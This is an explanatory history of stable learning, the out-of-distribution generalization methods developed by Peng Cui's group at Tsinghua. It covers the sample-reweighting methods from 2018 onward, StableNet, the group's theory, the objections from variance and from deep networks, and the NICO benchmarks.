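# Peng Cui's Students and Collaborators and the Spread of Stable Learning in China

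## How stable learning began at Tsinghua, up to 2018

Stable learning is a family of machine-learning methods that train a model on data from one setting so that its predictions hold in settings it has not seen. The methods developed around Peng Cui, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and drew heavily on causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effect of one variable on another. Cui received a PhD from Tsinghua in 2010, according to a talk notice from Peking University's statistics centre (北大统计科学中心, 2022). By September 2026 he was a professor in Tsinghua's computer science department and chief scientist of 稳准智能 (Wenzhun Zhineng), a company that builds models for tabular data (张, *Beijing News*, 2026). Kun Kuang, a doctoral student whom Cui co-advised, did much of the early work.

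### Why models fail on unfamiliar data

Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), minimizes a model's average error on the training data. This is sensible if later data come from the same probability distribution, which is called the i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) assumption. A hospital that buys a model trained on another hospital's patients can't be sure this assumption holds. Any difference between the training data and the data in use is a distribution shift. Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalization means continuing to perform well under a shift that was unknown during training.

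Shen, Cui and colleagues (2017), in *On Image Classification*, describe a dog classifier trained mostly on photographs of dogs on grass. Grass appears with the label "dog" so often that the classifier gives it a large weight and then misses a dog standing in snow. The link between grass and dogs is a spurious correlation, one that can vanish or reverse elsewhere. Tutorial slides by Cui, Kuang and Li, *Causally Regularized Machine Learning*, give the simpler example of ice cream and sunglasses, which both sell well in summer, so sales of one predict sales of the other without affecting them.

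Statisticians had a remedy for one kind of shift long before this. Under covariate shift the inputs change in frequency while the relation of outcome to inputs stays the same. Shimodaira proposed in 2000 to give each training example a weight equal to the ratio of two densities,

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{test}}(x)}{p_{\text{train}}(x)}.$$

If snow appears in 5% of the training photographs and 50% of the test photographs, each snowy training photograph gets a weight of 50/5, or 10. The weighted training error then estimates the error on the test data. But calculating the weight requires knowing how common snow is in the test photographs, and a company that must finalize its classifier before its users take their pictures doesn't know that.

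Other researchers had dropped that requirement by training on several datasets and looking for relations that held in all of them. Their methods depend on how varied the datasets are, and in the worst case the computation some of them require grows exponentially with the number of features. The Tsinghua group wanted to work from a single training set, without any information about the test set.

### From treatment effects to prediction

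Kuang came to the problem from causal inference. Kuang's publication list before 2018 covers promotion strategies in social media and the estimation of treatment effects, including two 2017 papers on treatment effects. Kuang wrote both with Cui, Shiqiang Yang, the other co-advisor, and Bo Li of Tsinghua's School of Economics and Management. Kuang completed the PhD in 2019 and now teaches at Zhejiang University.

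Kuang carried over a tool called confounder balancing. Suppose a researcher wants to use hospital records to find out whether a drug works. The patients who took it may be older than those who did not, so a raw comparison of recovery rates mixes the effect of the drug with the effect of age. Age is a confounder because it influences both who gets the treatment and how they fare. Balancing methods weight each patient so that the weighted average of every confounder is the same in the treated and untreated groups, then compare outcomes. These methods work for one or a few treatments that the researcher has picked in advance.

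In prediction, nobody knows in advance which feature matters. In their 2017 preprint, Zheyan Shen, Cui, Kuang and Li therefore treated each feature in turn as the treatment and all the others as its confounders. They described each image by which of 500 "visual words", or clusters of similar image patches, it contained. They used one set of image weights to balance all 500 at once and trained a logistic regression on the weighted images.

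To test this, Shen and colleagues collected photographs in ten categories, each with five contexts. For dogs, they trained on the contexts beach, car and grass and tested on snow. The new method's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was about 50% higher in that test than the best competitor's. Results in other categories were more mixed, and on bridges plain logistic regression had higher accuracy, 0.644 against 0.617. When the test photographs had the same mix of contexts as the training photographs, the method did about as well as a support vector machine, a standard classifier. Shen and colleagues left out convolutional networks, then the leading image classifiers, because a few thousand images were too few to train one.

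This preprint is from August 2017, and Kuang's year as a visiting student with the economist Susan Athey at Stanford began that September. The Tsinghua group had therefore written down the balancing loss at the centre of stable learning before the visit. But the group already knew Athey's published work, since the preprint cites a 2016 balancing method by Athey and co-authors and builds one of its baselines on it.

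*Stable Prediction across Unknown Environments* (Kuang, Xiong and colleagues, 2018) came out of the Stanford year. Athey, Cui and Li were the other authors. The paper kept the loss and added a formal statement of the problem, proofs and a neural network. In the long version, Kuang shares an equal-contribution mark with Ruoxuan Xiong, a graduate researcher in management science and engineering at Stanford. The version in the proceedings of KDD, a leading data-mining conference held in London that August, lists Cui second and Xiong fourth (Kuang, Cui and colleagues, 2018). Neither author order shows who supplied the proofs. Athey and Cui wrote together again in 2022.

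### The 2018 formulation

An environment, in the paper's terms, is one joint distribution of features $X$ and outcome $Y$, such as one hospital's patients. Features and outcome are all binary. For a set $\mathcal{E}$ of environments, with a dataset $D^e$ from each, the paper scores a model by two numbers:

$$\text{Average\_Error} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|}\sum_{e} \text{Error}(D^e)$$

$$\text{Stability\_Error} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|-1}\sum_{e}\left(\text{Error}(D^e) - \text{Average\_Error}\right)^2}$$

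The second is the standard deviation of the error across environments. A model that is equally bad in every environment scores zero on it, so the task is to make both numbers small using training data from only one environment.

This would be hopeless if anything at all could change between environments. The paper assumes that the features divide into stable features $S$ and noisy features $V$ such that, in every environment,

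$$P(Y \mid S, V) = P(Y \mid S),$$

with the right-hand side the same function throughout. For recognizing cats, ears and whiskers would belong to $S$ and the sofa to $V$. The assumption has two parts. Once the stable features are known, the noisy ones add nothing, and the relation of outcome to stable features never changes. That second part excludes Y|X shift, in which the relation itself moves. The analyst need not know which features are which, but the paper also assumes that no confounder has gone unobserved.

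The balancing loss then looks for example weights $W$ that make

$$\sum_{j=1}^{p}\left\| \frac{X_{-j}^{T}(W\odot X_{j})}{W^{T}X_{j}} - \frac{X_{-j}^{T}(W\odot(1-X_{j}))}{W^{T}(1-X_{j})}\right\|_2^2$$

as small as possible. Here $X_j$ is the column for feature $j$, $X_{-j}$ holds all the other features, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The first fraction is the weighted average of the other features among examples that have feature $j$, and the second is the same average among examples that lack it. The loss squares the gaps and adds them up over all $p$ features. A logistic regression runs on the weighted examples at the same time, and a penalty on the squared weights keeps a handful of examples from dominating.

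Kuang and colleagues prove that with unlimited data the weight $1/P(x)$ brings this loss to zero, where $P(x)$ is the probability of an example's whole combination of features. Examples with rare combinations get more weight than examples with common ones, so each of the $2^p$ possible combinations carries the same total weight. In the reweighted data all features are independent of one another, so the noisy features lose their correlation with the outcome. The stable features remain correlated with it because weights that depend only on $x$ do not change $P(y \mid x)$.

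### An example with two features

Suppose a stable feature $S$ and a noisy feature $V$ agree 80% of the time. The outcome $Y$ depends only on $S$, with $P(Y=1)$ equal to 0.9 when $S=1$ and 0.1 when $S=0$.

| S | V | Share of data | Weight 1/P(x) | Share after weighting | P(Y=1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.25 | 0.9 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
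| 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.1 |

Before weighting, $V$ seems to predict $Y$. The probability that $Y=1$ is $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$ when $V=1$ and 0.26 when $V=0$. In an environment where $S$ and $V$ agree only 20% of the time, these two probabilities swap, and a model that relied on $V$ would be wrong about three-quarters of the time. After weighting, $S$ is 1 in half of the examples for either value of $V$, so $P(Y=1 \mid V)$ is always 0.5. The balancing loss falls from 0.72 to zero.

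Weighting the examples reduces precision. Of 1,000 examples, 800 have weight 2.5 and 200 have weight 10. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted examples that would give the same precision. It equals the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, which here is $4{,}000^2 / 25{,}000 = 640$, or 64% of the data.

Accepting that drawback may bring no benefit. A logistic regression that includes both $S$ and $V$ needs no weights in this example, because $V$ explains nothing further once $S$ is included, and its coefficient goes to zero with enough data. More generally, under the paper's assumption, ordinary regression with unlimited data and a correct model already recovers $P(Y \mid S)$ and ignores the noisy features. Kuang and colleagues concede that ordinary least squares is sufficient for problems with few features and plenty of data.

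So the case for reweighting must rest on scarce data or a wrong model. The paper argues mainly from scarcity. When many features matter and examples are few, a method such as the lasso, which sets many coefficients to exactly zero, drops some features that belong in the model. The remaining coefficients absorb part of the missing effects, by amounts that depend on how the features correlate in the training data. If those correlations change, the predictions go wrong. A wrong model causes similar errors. If the outcome depends on a product of two stable features, a regression with no term for that product will instead use a noisy feature that correlates with it.

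The loss compares only the averages of single features, and these can all match while the features remain dependent. Suppose $V$ usually equals 1 when exactly one of two stable features is present, and no two of the three features are correlated. Equal weights already give a loss of zero, yet $V$ still predicts any outcome that depends on that combination. The weight $1/P(x)$ would remove the dependence, but an optimizer that starts from equal weights won't move toward it because the loss is already zero. The paper addresses this by adding interaction features, which means 3,160 pairs for 80 features.

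### Overlap, and why the paper adds a neural network

The theorem also requires what the paper calls overlap, meaning that each feature must have some chance of being 1 and some chance of being 0, whatever values the other features take. Every combination of features therefore has a positive probability. If snow never appeared in a photograph without a dog, no weighting could separate the two.

Exact balance in a finite sample requires more than that, because every combination of features must appear in the data. Twenty binary features have 1,048,576 combinations, and each further feature doubles that number. A sample of 4,000, the largest in the paper's simulations, covers at most 0.4% of them. By the paper's lemma, the worst-case imbalance reaches its maximum of 1 once half of the combinations are missing. The finite-sample result therefore guarantees nothing for the raw features in any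 of the paper's simulations. Kuang and colleagues call overlap a strong assumption and claim only that approximate weights will reduce the correlations among features.

To handle high dimensions, they use an auto-encoder, a neural network that compresses its input into a short code and is trained to rebuild the input from it. For each feature, the full method, Deep Global Balancing Regression, balances the code of the other features across that feature's two values. It also predicts the outcome from the code. Training alternates between updating the weights, the regression and the network. A shorter code leaves less to balance and makes extreme weights less likely, and the network can capture interactions that a plain logistic regression misses.

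This step has less theoretical support than the rest. The paper cites the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which guarantees that some map into a lower-dimensional space approximately preserves the distances between points. The existence of such a map is no evidence that a trained auto-encoder is one, or that its codes satisfy overlap. A further theorem bounds the method's error when balance is only approximate, and the bound includes a term that grows with the remaining dependence among the features.

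### The experiments

The simulations use 1,000, 2,000 or 4,000 examples and 20, 40 or 80 features, of which 40% are stable. The stable and noisy features start out independent in some simulations, while in others one kind causes the other. To create a spurious correlation, the researchers keep an example with probability $r$ if its noisy features match the outcome and with probability $1-r$ if they do not. They train at bias rates $r$ of 0.65, 0.75 and 0.85 and test across a range of rates. They compare their method with logistic regression, logistic regression with an auto-encoder, and the balancing method without an auto-encoder.

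Across these settings, both balancing methods gave steadier errors than their unbalanced counterparts, and the version with the auto-encoder did best. The margin widened as examples became scarce relative to features, which is consistent with the argument from scarcity. But plain logistic regression was also the wrong model, because the simulated outcome contains products of stable features, and the comparison does not separate this cause from scarcity.

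Kuang and colleagues point out that this way of selecting examples violates their assumption. Selecting on a match between $V$ and $Y$ makes the noisy features informative about the outcome even when the stable features are known, and no weights that depend only on the features can remove this dependence. They present the result as a sign that the method can help even where the theory does not guarantee that it will. In a second set of simulations, they select on a match between $V$ and a quantity computed from the stable features, which satisfies the assumption. The methods rank in the same order.

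Tuning the method requires several validation environments, but the researchers had only one dataset. They created the environments by resampling the training data to vary the features that were probably noisy, meaning those with little estimated effect after balancing. They then chose the settings that minimized Average_Error plus five times Stability_Error.

The real data came from an advertising campaign for Longchamp handbags on the Chinese messaging app WeChat in September 2015, with 14,891 "likes" and 93,108 "dislikes". The features included age, gender, number of friends and type of phone, each made binary by splitting it at its mean. With overlap in mind, the researchers kept only features that equalled 1 for between 20% and 80% of users. This condition is much weaker than overlap, which concerns combinations of features. In a first test, they again created the shift by biased selection,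 using a bias rate of 0.6 on four noisy features for the training data. The full method gave the most stable predictions.

For the second test, Kuang and colleagues used a shift they had not built. They trained on users aged 20 to 29 and tested on that group and on users aged 30 to 39, 40 to 49, and 50 or over. Their method was about level with its competitors among users in their twenties and had the lowest error in each of the three older groups. But its error varied more between groups than its competitors' errors did, so it did worse on Stability_Error, the measure that gives the approach its name. Kuang and colleagues attribute this to differences between the age groups in the share of users who liked the advertisement. When they resampled every group to the overall share, about 14%, their method came out ahead. The explanation is reasonable, because even a perfect model makes larger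 errors where outcomes are harder to predict. But the correction requires the outcomes of the test groups, which are not available when the environment is unknown.

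## From regression to deep networks: the students' methods and their limits, 2019 to 2025

The 2018 experiments did not separate errors caused by scarce data from errors caused by a wrong model. Zheyan Shen, another of Cui's students, studied errors of the second kind. In *Stable Learning via Sample Reweighting*, Shen, Cui and colleagues (2019) showed that correlated inputs can turn a small flaw in a linear model into a large error, even with unlimited data. Kuang was a co-author, as was Tong Zhang of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology.

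### How correlated inputs magnify a small flaw

Suppose the outcome is

$$y = x^{T}\beta + \beta_0 + b(x) + \epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is random noise and $b(x)$ is whatever the linear model misses, never larger than $\delta$. Let $\gamma^2$ be the smallest eigenvalue of the inputs' covariance matrix, which is their variance in the direction in which they vary least. Shen and colleagues prove that least squares can miss the true slopes by up to $\delta/\gamma$. For two standardized inputs with correlation $\rho$, $\gamma^2$ equals $1-\rho$. The bound is therefore $\delta$ when the inputs are uncorrelated, about $3.2\delta$ at a correlation of 0.9, and $10\delta$ at 0.99.

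Such errors can stay hidden in the training data. Suppose both true slopes are 1 and the fitted slopes are 4 and −2. The predictions are right whenever the two inputs are equal. For example, when both inputs are 1, the true and fitted slopes both give 2. But in a new environment where the first input is 1 and the second is −1, the correct answer is 0 and the model predicts 6.

Weights that remove the correlation bring $\gamma$ close to 1, so the flaw no longer grows. But the error from random noise increases with $\sqrt{E[w^2]/n}$, where $n$ is the number of examples and the weights average 1. The ratio $n/E[w^2]$ is the effective sample size, which fell to 64% of the data in the two-feature example. Reweighting therefore reduces bias but increases variance, and with few examples the added variance can outweigh the reduction in bias.

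To find the weights, Shen and colleagues build an artificial dataset by filling each column with random draws from the same column of the real data. Every feature keeps its own distribution but loses its connection to the others. They then train a classifier to distinguish artificial rows from real ones. The weight of a real row is the odds that the classifier gives to its being artificial:

$$w(x) = \frac{P(\text{artificial} \mid x)}{P(\text{real} \mid x)}.$$

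This method, SRDO (Sample Reweighted Decorrelation Operator), can also weaken nonlinear dependence, which the 2018 loss could miss.

In one simulation, the researchers used ten features in correlated pairs and placed the model's flaw in the direction where their theory predicts the most damage. With a correlation of 0.9 and 1,000 examples, SRDO had an average prediction error of 1.225 across test environments, compared with 1.476 for ordinary least squares. The standard deviation of the error was also lower, at 0.065 compared with 0.213. With 500 examples, the average errors were nearly equal, at 1.385 and 1.382, and SRDO's slopes were slightly less accurate.

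Shen and colleagues also trained on sale prices of houses in King County, USA, built from 1900 to 1919, and tested on houses built in six periods up to 2015. SRDO had the lowest average error, and its advantage came from the four later periods. The gain was moderate on the WeChat advertising data, which Shen and colleagues attribute to weaker correlations among the features.

### Leaving some correlations alone

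Removing every correlation between features wastes data. Suppose two binary features, each present half the time, agree in 95% of examples. Reweighting the examples to make the features independent cuts the effective sample size to 19% of the original. If the features are a cat's ears and whiskers, which go together in every environment, the model gains little from separating them.

Shen's next method, in *Stable Learning via Differentiated Variable Decorrelation* (2020), groups variables by how stable their correlations are across environments. The weights then remove correlations only between groups, so ears and whiskers can stay correlated with each other while the sofa is decorrelated from both. But the method needs unlabelled data from several environments, so Shen gave up the group's original aim of working from a single training set. A hospital using it would need patient records from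 other hospitals, though not those patients' outcomes.

### StableNet

Both of Shen's methods start from a table of features, while an image network learns its own features during training. These features can depend on one another in complicated nonlinear ways, and learning a weight for every image at once takes too much memory and computation. Xingxuan Zhang worked on both problems. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Stable Learning for Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, presented a method called StableNet, which repeats five steps for each batch of images:

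1. The network converts each image into a row of features.
2. The algorithm passes each feature through several random cosine functions, $h(x)=\sqrt{2}\cos(\omega x+\phi)$, drawing $\omega$ from a standard normal distribution and $\phi$ uniformly between 0 and $2\pi$. These are random Fourier features.
3. For each pair of features, it computes the covariances between the cosines of one and the cosines of the other, then adds up their squares.
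4. It adjusts the images' weights to make the total over all pairs as small as possible, while keeping the average weight at 1.
5. The network takes a training step on the weighted classification error.

The method uses cosines to detect nonlinear dependence. If $A$ is symmetric around zero and $B=A^2$, their covariance is zero even though $A$ determines $B$. Cosines of $A$ and of $B$ generally have a nonzero covariance, so step 3 detects the connection. Zhang and colleagues use about five cosines per feature because earlier work found that number sufficient in practice.

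In symbols, step 4 looks for

$$w^{*}=\arg\min_{w}\sum_{i<j}\left\|\hat{\Sigma}_{ij;w}\right\|_F^2,$$

where $\hat{\Sigma}_{ij;w}$ is the weighted matrix of covariances for features $i$ and $j$, and the squared norm is the sum of its squared entries.

A single batch is too small a sample for judging dependence across the whole training set. StableNet therefore keeps $k$ stored blocks of features and weights, each the size of a batch. It joins them to the current batch in steps 3 and 4 but adjusts only the current weights. Afterwards it updates each block:

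$$Z_{\text{stored}} \leftarrow \alpha Z_{\text{stored}}+(1-\alpha)Z_{\text{current}},$$

and likewise for the stored weights. Blocks with a large $\alpha$ change slowly and keep a longer memory. Memory use now depends on the size and number of the blocks, not on the size of the dataset. But each stored row is a blend of features from unrelated images, so the blocks are only a rough summary of the data. Without them, accuracy varied noticeably more. Once training ends, the network makes predictions without any weights.

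Zhang and colleagues tested StableNet on four datasets. PACS contains photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and VLCS combines four photo collections. MNIST-M places handwritten digits on photographic backgrounds, and NICO shows objects in labelled contexts. Most of the tests followed the domain generalization pattern of training on several domains, such as photos and sketches, and testing on one held out. In the "unbalanced" tests, one training domain supplied five times as many images as each of the others. The NICO test also used different contexts for different categories. On MNIST-M, the background most common behind one digit in training appeared behind another digit in testing.

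| Test | Unweighted network | Best competitor | StableNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS, unbalanced | 72.93% | 76.06% | 79.66% |
| VLCS, unbalanced | 61.54% | 64.54% | 67.99% |
| NICO, unbalanced, varying contexts | 51.71% | 57.59% | 59.76% |
| MNIST-M, average of seven settings | 83.82% | 86.11% | 87.94% |
| PACS, balanced | 79.90% | 85.15% | 84.69% |
| VLCS, balanced | 72.48% | 76.18% | 77.65% |

StableNet beat the unweighted network in every comparison. On MNIST-M the gap was widest, at 75.46% to 66.11%, when the misleading background appeared in 95% of a digit's training images.

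The comparison with competitors is weaker evidence. For balanced PACS, Zhang and colleagues took the competitors' figures from the original papers, and a method called RSC scored higher than theirs. They designed the unbalanced tests themselves and ran the competing methods with the settings from those papers. Other researchers had chosen these settings for different tests, so better tuning might have narrowed the gaps. All the results date from 2021 and come from small networks, mostly the 18-layer ResNet-18, so they are a poor guide to how the method would perform on current image models.

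### What the weights can guarantee

By 2021 the group had several reweighting methods but no general proof that they select the right features. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Analysis on Independence-driven Importance Weighting for Covariate-shift Generalization*, supplied one. Renzhe Xu, the first author, was also a student at Tsinghua. The central concept is the minimal stable variable set, the smallest set $S$ of features for which

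$$E[Y\mid S]=E[Y\mid X].$$

This is weaker than the 2018 condition, which concerned the whole distribution of the outcome. A feature that changes only the spread of the outcome, not its average, is not in the set.

The proof treats reweighting as a way of selecting features. A linear regression runs on the weighted data, and the features with nonzero coefficients are the selected ones. Xu and colleagues establish two results, and the first is stronger than the second:

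- If a feature is outside the minimal stable set, its coefficient is zero under *any* weights that make all the features independent.
- If a feature is inside the set, *some* weights of this kind give it a nonzero coefficient.

The first result rests on the same reasoning as in 2018. The second cannot be as strong because a linear regression misses some real effects. Suppose the outcome is the square of a feature. If the weights make the feature's distribution symmetric around zero, its coefficient is zero and the regression discards it, but if they make the distribution lopsided with the same mean, the coefficient is not zero. Xu and colleagues call such failures very rare, but their theorem does not show how to identify the weights that avoid them. It also treats relevant features one at a time, so it does not by itself guarantee that the regression can find them all with a single set of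 weights.

Both results assume perfect weights and infinite data. They also assume that the shift is pure covariate shift, that the test data contain only inputs that were possible in training, and that every combination of feature values is possible, which is the overlap condition. For finite data, Xu and colleagues bound the error in the coefficients by two main terms, one that shrinks as the sample grows and one that comes from imperfect weights and remains however large the sample is.

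As in the 2018 setting, a model flexible enough to learn $E[Y\mid X]$ exactly needs no weights even under these conditions. Yu, Cui and colleagues acknowledge this in *Stable Learning via Sparse Variable Independence* (2022), where they explain that they have to make the model in their simulations somewhat wrong because ordinary training would otherwise find the stable variables by itself.

The theory also does not cover StableNet. It concerns weighted least squares on fixed features, and Xu and colleagues note that their definition may not apply to classification with more than two categories, which all four of StableNet's datasets have.

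### The objection from variance

The group's later experiments show that reweighting can increase prediction error. Han Yu and co-authors simulated data in which the stable features were strongly correlated, and compared least squares with SRDO and DWR. DWR, which Kuang and others published in 2020, chooses weights to minimize the squared covariances between all pairs of features. With 1,000 training examples, the average error was 0.435 for least squares, 0.586 for DWR and 0.601 for SRDO, although the errors of both reweighting methods varied less than those of least squares. DWR's effective sample size fell to as little as a tenth of the data.

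Yu's remedy, Sparse Variable Independence, alternates between weighting samples and selecting features. After a first round of weighting, a sparse regression estimates the probability $\mu_i$ that each feature $i$ is stable. The next round multiplies the covariance of features $i$ and $j$ by $1-\mu_i\mu_j$ before squaring it. If both probabilities are 0.9, the factor is 0.19 and the method does little to decorrelate the pair, but if one is 0.9 and the other 0.1, the factor is 0.91 and the method tries much harder to decorrelate them. The method achieves much of what Shen's grouping did, without data from other environments. Finally, an ordinary unweighted model is trained on the selected features.

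Yu and colleagues also prove that a sparse regression can select the right features once the correlations between stable and noisy features are weak enough, so the weights don't have to be perfect. In the simulation with 1,000 examples, the error was 0.356, well below that of least squares. But the noisy features in these simulations were only weakly correlated with one another, which favors the method.

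*Sample Weight Averaging for Stable Prediction* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) later tested a harder case, in which the correlations were strong within both groups of features. With 1,000 examples and a strong spurious correlation, Sparse Variable Independence had an error of 0.706, compared with 0.602 for least squares and 0.488 for SRDO.

The 2025 remedy is to compute the weights ten times from different random starting points and average the results. Many different sets of weights can remove the same correlations, and the paper contains a proof that, for simplified versions of DWR and SRDO, an average of such solutions is also a solution. Averaging reduces the variance caused by random differences between runs, but not any bias they share. The next table gives average errors when only the stable features are strongly correlated.

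| Method | 1,000 examples | 2,000 examples | 15,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.393 | 0.388 | 0.382 |
| DWR | 0.600 | 0.464 | 0.391 |
| DWR, averaged | 0.507 | 0.407 | 0.375 |
| SRDO | 0.405 | 0.410 | 0.428 |
| SRDO, averaged | 0.392 | 0.407 | 0.418 |
| Sparse Variable Independence | 0.376 | 0.380 | 0.409 |
| Sparse Variable Independence, averaged | 0.359 | 0.376 | 0.340 |

Averaging helped every method, but averaged DWR beat least squares only at 15,000 examples. SRDO's results do not fit the variance explanation, because its average error rose as the amount of data increased. Its weights depend on how well a classifier estimates the odds, and poor estimates may be the larger problem here. Of the three methods, only Sparse Variable Independence with averaging clearly beat least squares at 1,000 examples.

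Yue He, another student, stopped trying to make features independent. *Covariate-Shift Generalization via Random Sample Weighting* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2023) assigns samples random weights that depend only on the inputs. Each set of weights simulates a new environment, whereas Jiashuo Liu's methods search for environments already hidden in the data. The weights change the outcome's correlation with the noisy features but not its relation to the stable ones. A penalty then favors features whose coefficients hold steady across the simulated environments.

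He and colleagues prove that the stable coefficients vary less than the noisy ones. But they assume that the stable features' correlation with the part of the outcome the model misses also varies less, which is close to assuming the conclusion. In a simulation with ten features, the method's average error was about 0.42, against 0.58 for ordinary training, 0.52 for DWR and 0.59 for SRDO. In another simulation, using environments made by clustering the inputs gave a slightly lower error than the method did, 0.525 against 0.534.

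### The objection from large networks

A separate objection to StableNet concerns its use of weights on training examples. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018), Byrd and Lipton found that such weights affect a neural network early in training but gradually lose their influence. For most of the weight ratios they tried, between 256:1 and 1:256, the final network was indistinguishable from one trained without weights.

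The likely reason weighting has little effect in deep networks is that a large network can classify every training example correctly and push its error on each toward zero. A weight multiplies that error, so even a weight of ten leaves it close to zero. The clearest case is a linear classifier that can separate its training data perfectly. Gradient descent on the logistic loss then approaches the boundary with the widest margin, whatever positive weights the examples have. In *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021), Xu, Ye and Ruan, who are not part of the Tsinghua group, gave a formal account in terms of margins and the behaviour of gradient descent. A later replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), reached the same conclusion as Byrd and Lipton.

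Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularization, a penalty on large parameters, partly restores the effect of sample weights where it fades. Batch normalization, which rescales a network's internal signals during training, also helps, according to *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024). StableNet's networks use both and train for only 30 or 60 passes through the data. StableNet also recalculates its sample weights for every batch.

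There is some evidence that the method's weights do matter. On NICO, the full method did better than a version that was identical except that its weights removed only linear correlations. However, Zhang and colleagues did not test whether the benefit persists with longer training or a weaker penalty, so the objection remains unresolved.

Neither the StableNet paper nor Renzhe Xu's theoretical work discusses Byrd and Lipton's finding. Xu's theory can't show whether weights keep their influence in a deep network, because it covers linear regressions that are too simple to fit every example, and in those the weights do keep their influence. Sparse Variable Independence avoids part of the problem by training its final model without weights, but it works by keeping or discarding columns of a table. An image network has no such columns at the start, so StableNet still relies on weights throughout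 training.

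## How the framing reached other researchers, 2019 to 2024

The group had begun to teach stable learning as a research area while Cui's students were still working on the variance that reweighting causes. In 2019 Cui gave one tutorial with Tong Zhang at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, and another with Kuang and Bo Li at ICME, a multimedia conference. The abstract of the ICML tutorial, *Causal Inference and Stable Learning*, lists definitions of stability and robustness, a set of algorithms and a benchmark. The tutorials presented the term to audiences outside Tsinghua, but they left no record of who later used it.

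### The case for causal ideas in prediction

Cui, Kuang and Li gave the ICME tutorial the same title. Their slides compare two hospitals. In the first, cancer patients with higher incomes survive more often. In the second, survival has little to do with income, so a model trained in the first will misjudge its patients. The presenters trace correlations to causation, confounding and sample selection, and argue that only those due to causation are stable and explainable.

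The earlier argument went from reweighting to independent variables, then to causal variables, and then to stable prediction. Another slide gives a "more direct logic" that skips the causal variables. By 2019, then, the group could justify its methods without claiming that they identified causes.

Liu, Cui and five others at Tsinghua next compared stable learning with competing methods. *Towards Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (Liu, Shen et al., 2021) sorts methods by whether they change how a model represents its inputs, how it learns to predict from them, or what objective it optimizes. It puts stable learning in the second group, among the methods that need no environment labels. Invariant learning, a better-known approach in the same group, usually needs data from several labelled environments. Distributionally robust optimization, which is in the third group, also needs no environment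 labels. It minimizes the worst error over a set of distributions around the training data, but a set large enough to include the real test distribution can leave the model with little confidence in any prediction. This classification makes a fair case for stable learning, though the method's developers devised it.

Cui and Athey published the best-known statement of the idea in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2022. They argue that causal ideas can improve prediction itself where stability, explainability and fairness matter. Researchers usually present causal inference as an addition to machine learning, useful for decisions such as whether to give a patient a drug. Cui and Athey offer stable learning as common ground between the careful modelling of causal inference and the black-box methods of machine learning.

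Liu and colleagues describe the links to explainability and fairness in more detail. A model that relies on causal relationships should generalize well and, as a by-product, its reasons should be easier for people to understand. For fairness, they treat groups defined by a sensitive attribute such as sex as environments, so a method that performs equally well in every environment would also perform equally well for every group.

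The links to causality and fairness are weaker than the link to stability. Renzhe Xu shows that the features stable learning selects belong to the outcome's Markov boundary, the smallest set of variables that contains all the available information about the outcome. That set can include effects as well as causes. Fever helps predict an infection because the infection causes it, so a stable model may use fever without identifying any cause of the illness. A lender's model can be equally accurate for two groups and still reject one more often, so stable accuracy does not guarantee fairness. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that definitions of fairness conflict, and claim the link only where the invariance a method assumes is a reasonable definition of fairness.

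"Trustworthy AI" in this literature mainly means AI that is reliable under distribution shift, explainable and fair. The term doesn't cover what goals a system has, whether it might deceive its operators, or whether advanced AI could cause a global catastrophe. When Liu and colleagues warn of "catastrophic consequences", they are referring to wrong predictions in areas such as health care and driving.

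### NICO and NICO++

The tutorials also introduced NICO, an image dataset that Yue He built with Shen and Cui and presented in *Towards Non-I.I.D. Image Classification* (2019). Each image has one label for the object and another for its context, such as "dog" and "on grass". The dataset has nearly 25,000 images from Google and Bing, covering 19 kinds of animals and vehicles in 188 contexts.

The two labels let a researcher choose the type and size of the shift. For example, most dogs in the training images can be on grass while dogs in the test images are spread evenly over all contexts, or some contexts can appear only in the test images. In the hardest setting, the training images show other animals in the contexts reserved for the test dogs. If the test dogs are in snow, the training images show other animals in snow, so snow becomes a sign that the animal is not a dog.

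To measure the shift for a class $C$, He and colleagues compare the average features that a neural network $g$ extracts from the training and test images:

$$\text{NI}(C)=\left\|\frac{\overline{g(X^{C}_{\text{train}})}-\overline{g(X^{C}_{\text{test}})}}{\sigma(g(X^{C}))}\right\|_2.$$

The index divides by each feature's standard deviation, which puts all features on the same scale. In datasets the researchers built from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the index averaged about 2.7 and had a correlation of 0.95 with test error. In NICO, it averaged 3.85 for animals and 3.20 for vehicles, even when the researchers split the images at random. But like the 2018 balancing loss, the index compares only averages, so it misses shifts that change only how features combine.

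With NICO's images split randomly into training and test sets, a small network classified 49.6% of the animals and 63.0% of the vehicles correctly. Low scores on NICO therefore partly reflect difficult images and a small network, not just the shift between training and test data.

NICO's contexts also differ from one class to another, which rules out the standard domain generalization test of holding out the same domain for every class. *NICO++* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2022) fixed this with ten domains shared by all 80 categories and ten others specific to each category. The dataset has 232,400 images, selected from more than a million downloads, and two annotators had to agree on each one. The paper appeared in 2023 at CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference.

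Zhang and colleagues also proposed two measures for judging a benchmark. If a prediction is simply right or wrong, and models can be of any form, their measure of covariate shift is

$$\frac{1}{2}\int |p_{\text{train}}(x)-p_{\text{test}}(x)|\,dx.$$

If only snow varies, appearing in 5% of the training photographs and 50% of the test photographs, the result is $(0.45+0.45)/2=0.45$. The other measure, of concept shift, is the share of inputs whose labels would differ between the training and test domains.

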